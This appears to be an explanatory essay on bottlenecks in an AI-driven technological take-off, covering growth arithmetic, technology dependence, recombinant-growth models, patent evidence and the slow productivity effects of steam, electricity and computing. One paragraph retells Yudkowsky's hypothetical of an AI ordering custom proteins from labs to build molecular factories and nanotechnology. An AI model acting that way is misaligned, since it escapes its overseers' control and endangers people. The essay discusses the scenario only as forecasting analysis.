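# Bottlenecks in a rapid technological take-off: how quickly follow-on technologies arrive

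## The argument that one breakthrough brings the next

A technological take-off is a period in which new technologies arrive many times faster than before. Some forecasters expect advanced artificial intelligence to start one. They reason that a large enough breakthrough makes a series of later inventions possible, affordable or much easier, so that these follow-on technologies arrive within a few years. Critics reply that somebody still has to run the experiments, find the money and materials, build the plant and get permission to use it, and that making ideas easier to produce does not automatically speed up these steps.

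Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI forecasting at the evaluation group METR, makes one of the boldest versions of this argument. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026) quotes her prediction that a vast population of superhuman AI agents will probably invent things radically faster than people could. She thinks that a year or two into that process, they will likely have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". Molecular nanotechnology would be machinery that builds objects molecule by molecule.

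The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", after which people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected medicine to make giant strides every month, and guessed that it would all happen in 1978. Later writers mostly quote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the first ultraintelligent machine could design a better one and would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

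Taken strictly, that reasoning covers only one product, a machine that designs machines. Extending it to medicine or spacecraft requires further assumptions about what it takes to make them. An editor of the 1962 volume added a note to Good's essay saying that some scientific problems, with psychical research as the example, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) also treats an intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly improve machine intelligence, as a separate thesis from a general speed-up of technology or the economy.

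### Growth, bottlenecks and other terms

Suppose a bakery bakes 2 percent more bread every year. That percentage is its growth rate. Each year's increase builds on the year before, so output doubles in about 35 years, which is its doubling time. At 30 percent a year, output would double in less than three years. For a growth rate *g*, written as a fraction (0.02 for 2 percent), the doubling time in years is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*).

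Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at about 2 percent a year since 1900. He defines "explosive growth" as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year. Other writers set the threshold at 20 percent, but all of them mean roughly ten times today's rate. In growth models, the term can also mean growth whose rate keeps rising. At 30 percent a year, a bakery that sells 100 loaves a day would sell roughly 100,000 a day after 26 years.

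Rob Wiblin, interviewing Cotra for 80,000 Hours, said that forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth range from an extra 0.3 percentage points a year to growth of 1,000 percent a year or more. The economy would double in about thirty years at the low end and in a few months at the high end.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 690 years | Cotra's rough figure for 3000 BC |
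| 2% | 35 years | Output per person in the leading economies since 1900 |
| 3% | 23 years | World output in recent decades |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Davidson's threshold for explosive growth |
| 1,000% | 3.5 months | High-end forecasts for an economy run by AI |

Productivity is the output from each hour of work or unit of any other input. A mixer raises it by letting one baker knead as much dough as three used to. Most inventions raise productivity once, and growth then continues at its old rate. Planned Obsolescence's *Could AI accelerate economic growth?*, a post in a newsletter on AI forecasting, accepts this account for nearly all technology, including the AI that existed when it was written. It also quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubts that any one new technology will raise growth by even a single percentage point a year.

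A general-purpose technology is one with uses across most of the economy. Electricity, for example, provides light, power and refrigeration to businesses as different as bakeries and dental practices. A general-purpose enabling technology meets a stricter standard because it eases the main constraints on developing and producing many other technologies at once. The whole argument for a take-off depends on AI meeting this stricter standard.

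A bottleneck is an input or step whose slow growth limits the output of the whole process, however abundant everything else becomes. If a bakery's only oven is always full, hiring another baker won't produce more bread.

Each improvement to a technology tends to take more research than the last, which economists call diminishing returns to research. A baker's first week on a recipe may improve it a great deal, while the next improvement of the same size takes a month and the one after that a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites the best-known measurement, in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Adding researchers also helps less than proportionally, since ten bakers working on one recipe at once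 will duplicate much of each other's work.

### The four premises

With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Technologies form chains, in which one makes the next possible, affordable or much easier.
2. At each link of the chain, the scarce input is skilled thinking.
3. The breakthrough supplies skilled thinking in bulk.
4. The other inputs (experiments, equipment, materials, energy, permission) are not scarce, or can expand quickly.

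Therefore the follow-on technologies arrive fast, and they transform the economy.

Yudkowsky gives an unusually concrete example of the chain that premise 1 describes. An AI improves itself until it can predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting custom proteins to build molecular factories. The factories give it nanotechnology, which it uses to make much faster processors. In this story, the only significant delays come from working out what to do next, because the physical steps take days and the laboratories already own the equipment for the first one.

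The case for premise 2 is partly historical. *Could AI accelerate economic growth?* puts today's research workforce at about 20 million people and guesses that research effort two thousand years ago was a thousandth of that. Over the same period, world economic growth rose from below 0.1 percent a year to about 3 percent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, treats the supply of skilled researchers as what has historically driven and limited technological progress. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* makes a theoretical case that labour is probably the only major input that fails to keep pace, because an economy can use extra income to buy more machines and buildings but cannot readily use it to increase its population. None of this quite establishes the premise. Laboratories, markets and energy supplies grew along with the number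 of researchers, so thinking may have been only one of several scarce inputs.

Premise 3 has the steepest growth figures. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates from trends that the research effort AI systems could supply grows at least 25-fold a year, and expects this to continue after AI matches the whole human research workforce. It concludes that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. Denain and Ho, who are sceptical of other parts of the argument, find it quite plausible that automating AI research would quickly produce AI far better than human experts.

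It is not fully settled how much premise 3 needs to claim. A plain-language summary of Davidson's work from the funder Coefficient Giving sets the threshold for explosive growth at AI that can replace people in most jobs, including frontier science, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories. That threshold includes physical work as well as thinking. Cotra's forecast separates the two. She expects AI that beats the best human experts at anything they can do remotely from a computer, probably in the early 2030s, and perhaps a year or two later, robots under its control that run the chip factories and gather the raw materials. The more physical work the breakthrough itself includes, the less premise 4 has to establish.

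Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that she doubts regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. Her reasons are specific to that industry, which is lightly regulated, keen on new technology and already automating its own research as fast as it can. Hospitals and electricity grids are not like that, so her estimate is little guide to how long adoption would take there.

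### Slowed or decoupled

Opponents of the argument rarely dispute that technologies build on one another. They deny premise 2 or premise 4.

Those who reject premise 2 think that a lack of skilled thinking is not the main bottleneck even now. Denain and Ho raise this doubt when they ask whether a shortage of extremely capable workers is really the primary bottleneck to wild technological progress. Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing a job and cannot easily write down, is another reason for doubt, because more reasoning may not supply it. It is one of the issues that Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee dispute in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate about when AI systems could maintain and reproduce themselves with no people left to help. Cotra thinks this will be possible soon, while Lee thinks it may never be.

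One can accept premise 2 and still deny premise 4. In a bakery, bakers may well be the scarce input today, and hiring more of them will help until the oven is full. Similarly, a large supply of artificial researchers could remove the present bottleneck, and progress could then immediately be limited by another, such as test facilities, copper or a licensing office. Economists who hold the weak-links view generalise this into a theory in which the scarcest necessary task limits output.

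Either denial can lead to a milder or a more severe conclusion. The milder one is that bottlenecks have *slowed* the chain. The breakthrough still brings the follow-on technologies, but later than the supply of thinking alone would suggest. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines technologies that are 500 years away at the present pace and estimates that superhuman AI with a hundredfold speed-up could develop them in "five years or so". This divides 500 by 100, which assumes that every part of the process speeds up a hundredfold. Suppose instead that nine tenths of it does and the last tenth, the waiting and building, does not speed up at all. The total is then 4.5 years plus 50, or about 55 years. This is eleven times slower than the essay's estimate but still nine times faster than the present pace, so a badly slowed chain can still be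 a take-off by any ordinary standard.

The more severe conclusion is that two technologies are *decoupled*, meaning that the first does not reliably lead to the second soon after. The early part of Yudkowsky's chain has been partly tested. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-prediction system, has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. No molecular factories have followed. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the AI he imagines also does the design work that comes next, whereas AlphaFold only predicts structures. The case suggests that a narrow breakthrough can fail to bring the next step any closer, but it is much weaker evidence about a general breakthrough.

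Theory has not settled the disagreement. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra explains that the two sides start from different stretches of history. Those who expect slow change look at the last 100 to 150 years, when electricity, radio, television and computers all arrived and growth at the frontier stayed near 2 percent. They infer that new technology keeps growth at 2 percent and gives no reason to expect more. Those who expect fast change look at the last 10,000 years, over which growth rates rose many times over. The recent figures are far more reliable than the ancient ones, but they come from a period in which nobody could manufacture researchers. Davidson gives the recent record more weight for the near future and the long record increasing weight further out, and concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. Epoch AI puts the odds at about even. According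 to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University who reviewed Davidson's work, thought the 30 percent figure implausible.

Cotra, who admits she favours the fast side, adds that when people on that side examine particular bottlenecks, they find reasons why growth might fall short of 1,000 percent, but no reason why it should stop at 2 or even 10 percent. If she is right, identifying a bottleneck is of little use without estimating how much delay it causes and for how long.

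Fast progress on average does not require fast progress in every field. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a century's worth of development could fit into a decade even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields moved fast enough. Even if that is right, someone waiting for a particular drug would notice little of this progress. Denain and Ho make a similar complaint about economic forecasts, since we could not infer from a hundredfold rise in world output whether anyone had built nanotechnology or reached another star. A nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe, no matter who develops it, so they want researchers to take one technology at a time, state what the AI can do and how many copies of it there are, and estimate how long the work would take, which they say almost nobody is doing.

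## How technologies depend on each other and how delays add up

Premise 1 supports a take-off only if each technology builds on earlier ones and follows the last one quickly. How quickly it follows depends partly on what it needs from its predecessor.

### Five kinds of dependence

Some technologies are strict prerequisites for others. For example, nobody can operate a communications satellite without a rocket that reaches orbit. The later technology cannot appear before its prerequisite, but people won't necessarily build it as soon as the prerequisite exists.

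A research tool such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, speeds up work that could have gone ahead without it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a study by Hill and Stein of AlphaFold's second version. The study found that after the release, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unavailable, relative to proteins with known structures. AlphaFold therefore seems to have changed which proteins biologists studied, though turning basic research on a protein into a drug still takes much more work.

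A technology may also have to wait for an input to become cheap enough. Lithium-ion batteries went on sale in 1991 and for most of the next two decades were used mainly in camcorders, phones and laptops. Cars need far more storage, so electric cars reached a mass market only after battery prices had fallen a long way. Adoption can rise suddenly in such cases, because a steady fall in price has little visible effect until it reaches the point at which buyers switch.

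A complement makes another technology worth having. Kevin Kelly describes the history of the video telephone on his blog, The Technium. The German post office demonstrated working prototypes in 1938. AT&T installed its Picturephone in New York phone booths after the 1964 World's Fair, never had more than about 500 paying subscribers, and cancelled the service ten years later. A video telephone is of little use until your friends have one too and a network can carry the pictures cheaply. Kelly suggests that the supporting technology may have been missing.

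Finally, somebody can take an idea from one technology and combine it with another idea. The Hubble Space Telescope's first images were blurred by a flaw in its main mirror. As Bazzichi and colleagues recount, scientists sharpened them with existing image-correction algorithms, and doctors later adopted the same algorithms for early screening. Nobody would have listed a space telescope as a step towards better medical screening, so this kind of dependence is nearly useless for forecasting particular technologies.

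Two technologies can depend on each other in several ways. Edison's light bulb needed an electricity supply to work, and Edison said he got the idea for a supply network by combining the bulb with the gas distribution system.

### When one technology reliably brings another

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "technology coupling" in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Two technologies are coupled if their timing is predictably related, so that developing one strongly tends to lead to the other. The other may be a necessary precursor or an obvious next step that people will find irresistible.

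Bostrom's main example is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. Well before anyone could make a faithful copy, researchers would probably have learned enough to build a cruder, brain-inspired AI, which he calls neuromorphic. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarises the worry that trying to build the emulation may produce the neuromorphic AI instead. Bostrom's practical concern was that there is little point in hurrying a desirable technology if a dangerous one comes with it.

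A technology can arrive soon after the one it depends on, or many centuries later. Sputnik went into orbit less than two months after the first successful flight of the type of rocket that carried it. But people were apparently flying paper lanterns on hot air before AD 200, and nobody went up in a hot-air balloon until 1783.

Kelly takes a stronger view in *Progression of the Inevitable*. Once the necessary supporting technologies exist, he expects the next step to emerge "as if on cue". Part of his evidence is the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray were rivals for the patent, and at least three other tinkerers had built working models years earlier. But examples like this favour his view, because a list of simultaneous inventions leaves out all those that nobody made for centuries after they became possible.

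Matt Clancy, an economist who writes about innovation, thinks that major technologies tend to arrive eventually, but that their timing, order and details can be influenced. That seems about right, but it supports premise 1 less than one might expect, because "eventually" could mean a wait of fifty years.

Sceptics can also make a chain look more fragile than it is. Gwern Branwen's essay *Technology Forecasting* criticises pessimists who settle on one route to a technology, find a difficult step in it and conclude that the technology will never arrive. If a route has three steps, each with an even chance of success, the whole route has a one-in-eight chance. With three such independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in three. In AI itself, an alternative route succeeded, since today's leading systems came from training on huge amounts of data and nobody had to emulate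 a brain first.

### Inventors who wait for each other

Complements cause further delay when different firms make them. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg analysed this problem in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995). They describe a general-purpose technology as one that is widely useful, keeps improving, and makes research more productive in the industries that use it. Their main modern example is the semiconductor. A better chip makes it more worthwhile to design a better hearing aid, and better hearing aids enlarge the market for chips.

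Each firm pays for its own research, but part of the benefit goes to the other. Suppose that improving the chip costs $10 million, redesigning the hearing aid costs another $10 million, and the two bring in $30 million together but nothing alone. If the firms split the revenue evenly, each makes a $5 million profit, but whichever invests first loses $10 million if the other never follows, so both may sensibly wait. If the hearing-aid maker can keep $22 million of the revenue, the chip maker gets only $8 million and will not invest, even though the project would have made a $10 million profit overall.

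When many industries could use the chip, each one that adopts it helps pay for improvements that benefit the others. No single customer takes this into account, so there is too little innovation and it comes too late. A large early buyer can get adoption and improvement started, as the American military did for semiconductors.

Abundant thinking would help with part of this problem. If AI cut each firm's research bill to $1 million, the chip maker's $8 million share would more than cover it. But if most of the $10 million pays for a production line, the chip maker has almost as much reason to wait as before.

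### Recombining ideas

The most explicit theory of how inventions multiply comes from the economist Martin Weitzman, whose *Recombinant Growth* (1998) treats each new idea as a cross between two old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Clancy works through an example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*.

1. Start with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 possible pairs.
2. Most pairs are useless (Clancy suggests "chicken ice cream"), but assume that 1 percent work. That adds 49 ideas.
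3. The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new. One percent of these adds another 61 ideas.
4. Repeat.

If people try every pair of ideas, a stock of *n* ideas grows to 100 + 0.01 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 in the next round. Growth looks ordinary at first. Once *n* is large, the next total is roughly *n*² ÷ 200, so 2,000 ideas become about 20,000 in one round and about 2 million in the round after that.

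Income per person has followed a similar pattern over two thousand years, with a long period of slow growth and then an explosion. Koppl and colleagues, whose 2019 paper Clancy discusses, get the same pattern from random tinkering and conclude that an industrial revolution was bound to happen somewhere. But growth in the leading economies has been steady for a century, which the arithmetic of pairs cannot explain by itself.

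Weitzman's explanation is that someone has to test the pairs. Clancy supposes that each test costs $1 million, so the entire output of the United States in 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. Testing the 1.6 million untried pairs in his fifth round would take less than a tenth of that output, but testing the 153 million in the sixth would take about seven times as much as the country produces. From then on, there are always more possible ideas than anyone can afford to test, and progress depends on how much income goes back into research. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is the ability to process potential ideas into usable form.

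Making trials ten times cheaper would extend the explosive phase by only one round. The same money would cover 210 million pairs, enough for the sixth round, but the seventh has more than a trillion. Growth after that phase would be faster, since each dollar would yield more ideas.

This assumes that the share of pairs that work stays constant, but there is no strong reason why it should. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones lets ideas vary in quality, so a new idea counts only if it beats the best already in use. In Clancy's illustration, where quality follows a bell curve, it takes about two tries to beat a technology of average quality, about six to beat one that is one standard deviation above average, and more than 3 million to beat one that is five standard deviations above. The number of combinations grows explosively, but so does the difficulty of finding a better one,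 and the two roughly cancel out to give steady growth.

For this to work, researchers must be able to sift through the combinations at almost no cost and spend money only on the promising ones. Jones's theory is therefore more favourable to premise 2 than Weitzman's, because good judgement can replace many trials. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), whom Clancy also covers, doubt that any intelligence could keep doing this forever. Just 266 ideas can form about as many combinations, of any size, as there are atoms in the observable universe. Their objection holds in the very long run, but it doesn't rule out decades of rapid progress, since a good searcher need not look at every combination.

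Bazzichi and colleagues have since added AI and competition to the theory. In their model, firms choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. The further apart the ideas are, the less often a combination succeeds, but the larger the improvement when it does. AI does some of the research tasks and helps most with distant combinations, so one might expect firms to try more of them.

Automating research also helps every competitor. A successful firm earns monopoly profits only until the next innovation displaces it, so its position is worth *profit* ÷ (*r* + *H*), where *r* is the yearly discount rate and *H* is the expected number of displacing innovations per year. With a discount rate of 5 percent and one displacing innovation every ten years, the monopoly is worth 6.7 years of profit. With one every year, it is worth less than one year of profit. Bolder combinations, when they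 succeed, also open up more opportunities for rivals, which shortens the monopoly further. Under some conditions, automating more research therefore pushes firms towards bolder combinations at first and towards safer ones later.

Growth may still rise, because small improvements can come more often. Two 4 percent improvements a year add up to less than a single 10 percent improvement, but three add up to more.

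The reversal depends on assuming that distant successes attract more competition. Without that assumption, more automation always leads to bolder research in the model. Gans (2025), whose work Bazzichi and colleagues review, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that modest AI favours incremental research and only very capable AI favours novelty. Theory has not settled whether AI will make research bolder or more incremental. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite Hao and colleagues (2026), who found that scientists who adopt AI publish about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied has narrowed by nearly 5 percent. A narrower range would hurt follow-on technologies in distant fields, but the change so far is small.

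### Evidence from patents

Patents cite earlier patents, so researchers can measure how well progress in one field predicts progress in another. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, studied 1.8 million US patents applied for between 1975 and 2004. They used citations from 1975 to 1994 to map which fields build on which, and with what lag. They then predicted each field's patenting in 1995–2004 from this map and the number of recent patents in its upstream fields (the ones it tends to cite). Their main estimates leave out citations within a field, even though these are the majority, because a field can have many good years in a row for reasons other than its own earlier patents, such as government funding.

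In one comparison, the field of chemical coatings and the field of nuclear and X-ray technology had similar patenting rates in 1975–1984. The main outside field that coatings drew on then grew much faster than the main one that nuclear and X-ray technology drew on. After 1995, coatings grew twice as fast as nuclear and X-ray technology.

Across 36 broad fields, the predictions accounted for 55 percent of the variation in patenting, and a field with 10 percent more predicted patents had about 8 percent more actual ones. Some of that reflects large fields staying large. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared each field with its own average and removed changes common to all fields, the predictions explained 14 percent of the variation, but a 10 percent rise in predicted patents still went with a rise of about 8 percent in actual ones. Among 353 narrower classes, the corresponding rise was only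 3 or 4 percent.

They also checked whether demand from downstream fields could explain the pattern, and found that upstream progress mattered more. Their results hold only if the data include at least some computer and communications fields, so the computing boom of those years may account for part of the effect.

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological Interdependencies Predict Innovation Dynamics*, tested the same idea as a forecasting problem. Taking neighbouring technologies into account improved predictability by 20 percent on average over simpler models, and by 28 percent when the forecaster already knew the neighbours' future innovation rates. So the links between technologies are real, but much of what happens in a field has other causes.

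The links between technologies are also fairly local. In *Innovation network* (2016), Acemoglu and colleagues found that a class of patents depends mostly on about ten others. Kerr adds in a summary of the study that advances can matter a great deal to nearby disciplines but rarely affect very distant ones. Drugs are at the edge of the network, while electrical devices and materials processing are closer to the centre.

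These estimates give a rough idea of how a surge might travel along a chain of technologies. Suppose patenting rises tenfold in every field upstream of some narrow class. If each 10 percent rise upstream brings 3.5 percent more downstream, patenting in that class a little more than doubles. One step further, it rises by only about a third. With the higher estimate for broad fields, patenting rises sevenfold at the first step and fivefold at the second. Nobody has observed a tenfold surge, so these figures are only illustrative, and they ignore progress that feeds back into the fields where it began. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether large leaps behave like ordinary inventions.

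Production needs suppliers, skilled workers and specialised equipment, so even a strong link between patents would be a poor guide to it. In *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity*, Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025) looked at international trade and at employment in American and Brazilian cities, and found that industries grow faster in places that already have related industries. This is apparently because related industries share capabilities, and it matters most for complex products. An invention may therefore lead quickly to the next one in a place with the right related industries, and hardly at all elsewhere.

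### Adding up the delays

Even where one technology reliably leads to another, the steps in between take time. In a hypothetical example, getting from one technology to the next takes 10 years: 3 of thinking, 3 of experiments, 2 of building and 2 of waiting for approval. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, that step takes 0.3 years, but the others still take 7, for a total of 7.3. A chain of three such links shrinks from 30 years to about 22. Even if the thinking took no time, the chain would still take 21 years.

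| Steps that become ten times faster | One link | Three links in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 30 years |
| Thinking | 7.3 years | 21.9 years |
| Thinking and experiments | 4.6 years | 13.8 years |
| Thinking, experiments and building | 2.8 years | 8.4 years |
| All four | 1 year | 3 years |

Easing one constraint shortens a link by a larger proportion when the others have already been eased. Making approval ten times faster would shorten the original link by 18 percent, from 10 years to 8.2. Once everything else is fast, the same reform shortens it by 64 percent, from 2.8 years to 1. A technology that eases every constraint at once can therefore shorten the link far more than testing each constraint separately would suggest.

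The steps also affect one another. If better thinking reduces the experiments from three year-long rounds to one, the link takes 5.3 years and the chain about 16. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is how often that is possible.

A step often doesn't have to wait for the one before it to finish, so simply adding up the delays can overstate the total. In 2020, vaccine makers built up production before regulators had approved any of the vaccines, accepting that they might have to throw the doses away. If building and approval overlap completely, the 10-year link takes 8 years.

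Links can also overlap. If researchers can do the thinking for the second and third links while the earlier ones are still going through experiments, building and approval, the original chain takes 24 years instead of 30. Thinking ten times faster then cuts it to 21.3 years. This saves less than 3 years, compared with 8 when nothing overlapped, so people gain less from thinking faster if they are already good at planning ahead.

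When a technology needs several others that can develop side by side, it arrives only when the slowest of them is ready. For example, a new battery might need a cell design that takes 10 years and a mine that takes 9. If faster thinking cuts the design time to 7.3 years, the battery still has to wait for the mine, so it arrives only one year sooner.

When there are alternative routes to a technology, by contrast, only the fastest one matters. Suppose a second route to the same cell design takes 14 years, of which 10 are thinking. Nobody would choose it today. With thinking ten times faster, it takes 5 years, compared with 7.3 for the usual route. Estimates based on how people develop a technology now can miss such shortcuts, although in this example the shortcut wouldn't make the battery available sooner, because the mine would still take longer.

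## How long steam, electricity and computing took to change production

The delays in those examples are hypothetical, but historical records are good enough to measure the real delays for steam, electricity and computing. Each technology took decades to raise productivity much, but for different reasons, and more skilled thinking would have shortened some of the delays far more than others.

### Steam

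James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but in 1830 Britain still got as much power from water as from steam. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Nicholas Crafts (2004) estimated how much steam added to the growth of output per worker. His method, growth accounting, counts the gains from giving workers more engines and from making each unit of power cheaper. The calculation for factory engines between 1870 and 1910 is as follows.

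1. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, and engines earned 2.2 percent of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year.
2. The yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. Across 9.7 million horsepower, this saved about £38 million a year by 1910, or 1.8 percent of national output. Spread over 40 years, that adds 0.05 points a year.

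The total is 0.14 percentage points, and including railways and steamships raises it to 0.31. Before 1830, all steam technology together added no more than 0.02 points a year. Its contribution peaked at 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870. Crafts estimates the lag after Watt's engine at about 80 years.

Steam was slow to change production mainly because early engines were expensive to run. Watt's low-pressure engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, down from 30 pounds for earlier engines, but water power was still cheaper in many places. By the middle of the 19th century, high-pressure engines needed only 5 pounds. Mine engineers in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, had used them since the early 1800s, but they did not pay in textile mills until a better boiler appeared in the 1840s. Around 1850, engineers learned from advances in the theory of heat why high pressure worked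 so well, and they then put much more effort into developing it.

The history of steam supports premise 2 more than the other two histories do. Crafts attributes the delay to the time people took to understand steam's potential when science was still primitive. A better theory in 1770 might have saved decades, but engineers would still have had to learn to make boilers that could withstand the pressure.

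Steamships also depended on other technologies. A ship crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam power in 1838, but early steamships had to carry so much coal that they had little room for cargo. Steam voyages from Britain to the Far East became viable only by the 1890s, after engines had become more efficient and cheap steel had made hulls lighter. Railways spread much faster, so building was not always the slow step, even in the nineteenth century. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 Britain's railways were worth 30 percent of a year's national output.

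Crafts's figures leave out any improvements that steam prompted in other industries' methods. He thinks these were negligible before 1850 but may have been important afterwards, so including them would probably make the delay look longer.

### Electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1881. By 1899, electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 article and returned to it in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

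A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine turning long overhead shafts, with belts running down to the machines. Many firms that bought electric motors kept the shafts and belts, using each motor to drive a group of machines. The large gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts to support, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines in the order the work required. Workers could also rearrange one section without stopping the rest.

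David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, measured the effect using total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the cause must have been common to most of manufacturing.

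David and Wright attribute the slow adoption largely to the old factories, which still worked too well to be worth replacing. Suppose an old factory, whose building is already paid for, makes a shirt for $8 in wages, power and materials. A new electric factory needs only $6, but paying for its building adds $4 a shirt, for a total of $10, so the owner keeps using the old one. If the new factory needed only $3, the total would be $7, and the owner would replace the old one straight away. A large enough improvement can therefore overcome this kind of delay.

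More thinking would have helped less with electricity than with steam. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's 1990 article, engineers clearly saw electricity's potential by 1900. Modern electric factories appeared first in fast-growing industries such as tobacco and transport equipment, which needed new buildings anyway. Architects and engineers still had plenty to learn, because they had to work out the new designs one site at a time.

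Factories also needed cheap power, which became available after 1914 as utilities built large stations and regional networks. This depended partly on political changes that freed utilities from most regulation by towns. Meanwhile, war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70 percent faster than prices in a decade. Employers responded by choosing workers more carefully and keeping them longer. According to the summary of David's article, the spread of motors for individual machines statistically accounts for only about half of the 1920s acceleration.

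Even in a smooth transition, the biggest productivity gains come late. Suppose a new method halves the cost of a product. When the first 10 percent of production switches, the average cost falls from $100 to $95, or 5 percent. When the share rises from 50 to 60 percent, the cost falls from $75 to $70, or 6.7 percent. Adoption also tends to be fastest around the halfway point. If it follows a standard S-shaped curve, productivity in this example grows fastest when about 59 percent of production has switched. David argues more generally that the peak comes after the halfway mark, and American factories passed that mark at about the time their productivity surged.

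Britain started later than the United States, but it built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. British industry gained much less from the technology, however, and total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by only 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suggest that the United States had more of what the new factories needed, including experienced managers and workers with a high-school education.

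### Computing and the productivity J-curve

In 1987, about 16 years after the first microprocessor, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." One reason is that computers were less common than they seemed. By David's figures, computers provided about half a percent of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 14 percent in 1990.

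Crafts compares steam with estimates of what information and communications technology (ICT) added in the United States.

| Technology and period | Points added to yearly growth in output per worker |
|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain, 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain, 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain, 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| Steam, Britain, 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| ICT, United States, 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
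| ICT, United States, 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| ICT, United States, 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

When Solow was writing, computing was already adding more to productivity growth than steam ever had. Crafts suggests the real puzzle may be why people expected so much of it. The comparison slightly favors computing, because the American figures for computing allow more for improvements in quality.

Much of the remaining delay came from the changes firms had to make to use computers. David reports that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price. Staff had to learn new software, and somebody had to maintain the machines and reorganise the work. Companies can also keep old records and procedures indefinitely, since these don't wear out as factories do.

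*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows how such changes distort the statistics. Suppose a firm spends $100 a year on labour and equipment and produces $100 of goods. It then replaces worn-out equipment with computers that cost the same, and for three years its staff spend a tenth of their effort redesigning the business.

1. During those three years, the firm sells only $90 of goods. Statisticians see the same inputs producing less, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. In fact the firm is also producing $10 a year of something valuable, a better way of working, which the statistics leave out.
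2. In the fourth year, the staff return to their normal work. The redesign, which cost $30 in total, earns 10 percent a year, so sales rise to $103. Measured productivity jumps by 14 percent, because the statistics also leave out the redesign as an input.

If statisticians counted the redesign both as a product and later as an input, they would find no change in productivity. The official figures understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later, so a graph of the error dips and then rises like a J. Once firms invest in such changes at a steady rate, the two errors cancel and measured growth is about right again.

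The J-curve combines a real delay with a measurement error. Customers have to wait three years for the extra goods, however well productivity is measured. But weak productivity figures soon after a breakthrough are poor evidence that it has failed.

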